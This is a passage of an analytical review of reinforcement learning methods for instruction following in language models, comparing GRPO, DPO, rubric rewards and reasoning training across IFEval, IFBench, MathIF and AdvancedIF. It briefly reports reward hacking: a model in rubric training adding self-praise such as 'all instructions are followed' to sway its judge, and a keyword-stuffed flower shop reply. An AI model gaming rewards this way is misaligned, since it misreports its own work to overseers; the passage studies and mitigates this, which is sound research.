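GRPO beat DPO by nine or ten points on IFEval, but on IFBench it led by only about three points in one comparison and one point in the other, or roughly ten prompts and four prompts. This is good evidence that RL is better at teaching familiar constraints, but weak evidence that it generalises better. The two methods also trained on different answers, so the comparison isn't purely between algorithms. DPO used answers from five other models, whereas GRPO used the model's own answers, including its mistakes.

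The training that raised the model's IFBench score to 44.6% also lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5% to 21.3%. When Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 ignore the constraints and judge only how well the answers served the underlying request, it rated the model's answers from before the training higher. The flower shop reply made of repeated keywords is an extreme case of the same problem.

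Their remedy was to add a general reward model. If $V$ is the score for the constraints, $S$ the reward model's score and $\alpha$ a threshold, the total reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \alpha \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le \alpha \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The reward includes a bonus for a good answer and a half-point penalty for a poor one, but only if the answer has met constraints. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score back to 31.6%. IFEval was 86.1% and IFBench was 30%, which Pyatkin and colleagues call slightly lower. That understates the drop on IFBench, where the model kept less than a quarter of its gain on unfamiliar constraints. These scores are from 1,100 training steps, compared with about 2,000 in a typical run, so longer training might have preserved more of the gain.

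*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a wider range of qualities. Programs checked length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B judged everything else, such as style and content. The reward was the average of the two scores. The training set had 22,000 instructions with about six constraints each, and QwQ-32B had to judge roughly 78% of the constraints.

Applying this to the SFT version of Tülu 3 raised its strict IFEval score from 68.4% to 84.5%. The finished Tülu 3, trained with DPO on about 271,000 pairs as well as RLVR, scored 79.7%. The training prompts were all single messages in English, but scores also rose on the third turn of multilingual conversations, from 40.3% to 54.0%, and on following system prompts, from 33.2% to 54.7%.

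Peng and colleagues report no harm to the model's general abilities, but that result may depend on where the model starts. They started from an SFT version, which had not been trained on preferences and had little to lose, and its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9% to 22.0%. Pyatkin and colleagues found a loss, but they started from a DPO version, which had already gained a lot from preference training, and its score fell to 21.3%. The closeness of the two final scores may be partly luck, because the two teams' measurements differ by several points even for the same model.

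Peng and colleagues also varied the reward while keeping the prompts and the algorithm the same. With the judge, the model scored 72% on CFBench, a test with many kinds of constraint. When they removed the judge and rewarded only what programs could check, the score fell to 59%, below the untrained model's 63%. Using a weaker judge also lowered the IFEval score considerably, to 76.9%. That judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that doesn't reason first.

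In the experiment closest to a flagship, He and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with rubrics. A model wrote a rubric for each prompt, a judge model checked every item, and an answer earned a reward only if it satisfied them all. On AdvancedIF, the share of prompts with every item satisfied rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. The largest gain was in following system prompts, from 42.4% to 51.5%. The score on IFEval rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%, so the improvement would not have been visible on a test that simple.

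The original Maverick agreed poorly with human experts when judging answers for the reward, with an F1 score of 0.515. Training on expert verdicts raised that to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. Early in the experiments, the model being trained learned to get better verdicts from the judge by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed". He et al. added two items to every rubric, one against such self-praise and one against answers that break off before the end. They report that this solved the problem.

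Giving partial credit for partly compliant answers worked less well overall, with an average of 53.6%. It produced the best score on multi-turn conversations, 64.4%, but the score on complex single requests fell from 60.7% before training to 49.8%. One reason may be that a model can get most of the reward while always failing the hardest requirement.

He and colleagues show that more RL, with a better reward, can improve Maverick, a large chat model that had already been through post-training and was good at simple constraints. They didn't run SFT on the same prompts for comparison, so other training might have improved it too.

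### When training for reasoning weakens compliance

RL doesn't always help a model follow instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test of 420 prompts that add one to three checkable constraints to maths problems, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. The best of 23 open reasoning models met all the constraints in only 50.7% of prompts.

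To look for the cause, they trained four smaller models on maths in different ways. SFT used about 18,000 solutions written by QwQ-32B. RL used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. The largest effects were in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Prompts with all constraints met | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| SFT | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| SFT, then RL | 7.6% | 32.8% |
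| RL alone | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| RL alone, with a small extra reward for reasoning tags | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that both SFT and RL can weaken compliance. In this model, SFT weakened it more. When RL was added after SFT, the model complied on one fewer prompt out of 420, while its maths score rose by almost ten points. RL alone reduced compliance less than SFT did, and with the extra reward for tags, compliance fell by only six prompts.

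The other three models lost at most about two points under any of these methods. They started at around 10%, so they had little compliance to lose. The experiment is better evidence that training on maths doesn't teach a model to follow constraints than that it destroys an established ability.

We should expect this when the reward depends only on the final answer. A correct solution gets the same reward whether or not it contains forbidden commas, so compliance can rise or fall as the model changes in other ways.

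Pyatkin and colleagues ran nearly the opposite experiment on the same Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO to reward only whether the model satisfied constraints. The model reached 53.7% on IFBench, higher than their version of Tülu 3, but solved only 15.3% of school maths problems. They attribute the low maths score to the lack of any other post-training. In both experiments, GRPO improved performance on what was rewarded, but not reliably on other tasks.

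The findings that RL improves compliance and that RL weakens it are therefore compatible. Fu and colleagues suggest that reasoning and compliance are inherently in tension, but the results of Peng and colleagues are evidence against this. They used their constraint rewards to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Its strict IFEval score rose from 59.9% to 75.6%. Its school maths score rose from 87.0% to 90.0%, while its score on a harder maths test fell from 35.0% to 33.6%. At least in this model, compliance could improve a lot with almost no loss of reasoning ability.

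### The effect of thinking longer

Training for reasoning also makes models write longer chains of thought, and the length itself may affect how well they follow instructions. To test this without further training, Fu and colleagues inserted the word "Wait" each time a small reasoning model was about to stop thinking. As the insertions increased from two to eight, the model met a steadily smaller share of the constraints on easy maths problems.

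They think this happens because the instruction ends up too far from the answer. Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, which supports this explanation. But its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%, so the reminder may have distracted the model from the maths.

On AdvancedIF, however, longer thinking helped flagships or made no difference. He and colleagues ran the same models with normal and with minimal thinking:

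| Model | Minimal thinking | Normal thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 58.2% | 63.8% |

One finding is about pushing a small model to think past the point where it would have stopped, and the other is about letting a flagship think for as long as it normally does. A flagship can also use the time to draft an answer and check it against the request, if it has been trained to. The maths models' training didn't encourage this, because their reward ignored the constraints.

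The table also helps to separate the effect of thinking time from that of training. With minimal thinking, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.6 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than twice its lead with normal thinking. So longer thinking can't explain the improvement between these two flagships, unless "minimal" means different things for them. Something in the model itself changed, but the scores don't show whether it was RL, SFT or pre-training.

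The effect of RL can also depend on how long the model is allowed to think. Fu and colleagues continued RL on a small reasoning model and gave no reward to answers that ran past a length limit. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, compliance with instructions rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, while the maths score fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14.3% and the maths score rose to 39.8%. The changes in compliance amount to 8 and 12 prompts, so their direction is more credible than their size.

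### New ability or more dependable answers

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Peng and colleagues take the second position, drawing on 2025 work by Yue and co-authors. In this view, RL raises the probability of correct answers that the model could already sometimes produce. If so, the model without RL should do nearly as well as the trained one when given enough tries.

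The way RL works gives this view some support, because training can only reinforce answers that the model has produced. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one of its 16 attempts will succeed about 81% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, this falls to 1.6%, and the rest of the time there is no correct answer to reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* makes the more ambitious claim that RL can find ways of reasoning that human examples wouldn't contain. It describes reasoning strategies, such as going back over earlier steps, that became more common during RL although nobody had taught them. Success on easier problems could also change how a model approaches harder ones, allowing it to find solutions it would almost never have found before. Whether that counts as a new ability or a new combination of old ones depends partly on how "ability"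 is defined.

A model given hundreds of tries can get a short numerical answer right by luck, so one success is poor evidence that it could solve the problem. This matters less for an instruction with several constraints, which is harder to satisfy by accident.

For instruction following, the evidence fits the second view fairly well. Peng and colleagues found that Tülu 3's SFT version satisfied over 20% more IFEval prompts at least once in 64 tries than in a single try. If they mean percentage points, it satisfied about 88% of prompts or more in 64 tries, compared with 84.5% in a single try after RL. So RL could have produced the whole gain by making the model succeed regularly on prompts it already satisfied occasionally. But they didn't also give the RL-trained model 64 tries, so they can't rule out that it gained new ability.

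For someone who wants a reliable assistant, making existing ability dependable is most of what matters. If RL raises the chance of meeting a request from 30% to 95%, the chance of five successes in a row rises from 0.2% to 77%, even though the chance of at least one success in 64 tries stays at practically 100%. This kind of improvement can't help with requests the model never gets right, or supply a fact it never learned.

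### How far the results apply to flagships

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to train several times. The direction of their results is likely to carry over to flagships better than the size of the gains. A small model that meets a quarter of IFBench's constraints has far more room to improve than a flagship that meets three quarters. In Tülu 3, all the training after SFT raised the IFEval score by 9.6 points for the 8B model but only 3.6 for the 405B model.

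Flagship developers also use a different training setup from these experiments. They can reward maths, constraints, style and honesty in the same run, using better judges than most academic teams have. This should reduce the damage from any single narrow reward, but OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that such damage can still occur.

The best evidence for a model of flagship size comes from DeepSeek-R1. After its first SFT stage, it gained 11.6 points on IFEval, and the two RL stages contributed 5.5 of them, a little under half. This result covers only one model, from January 2025, and one test of simple constraints. RL may account for more or less of the improvement in newer flagships, and there are no comparable figures for how well R1 justified its answers at each stage. Any developer that saves copies of its model during training could test them and publish the scores, as DeepSeek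 did.
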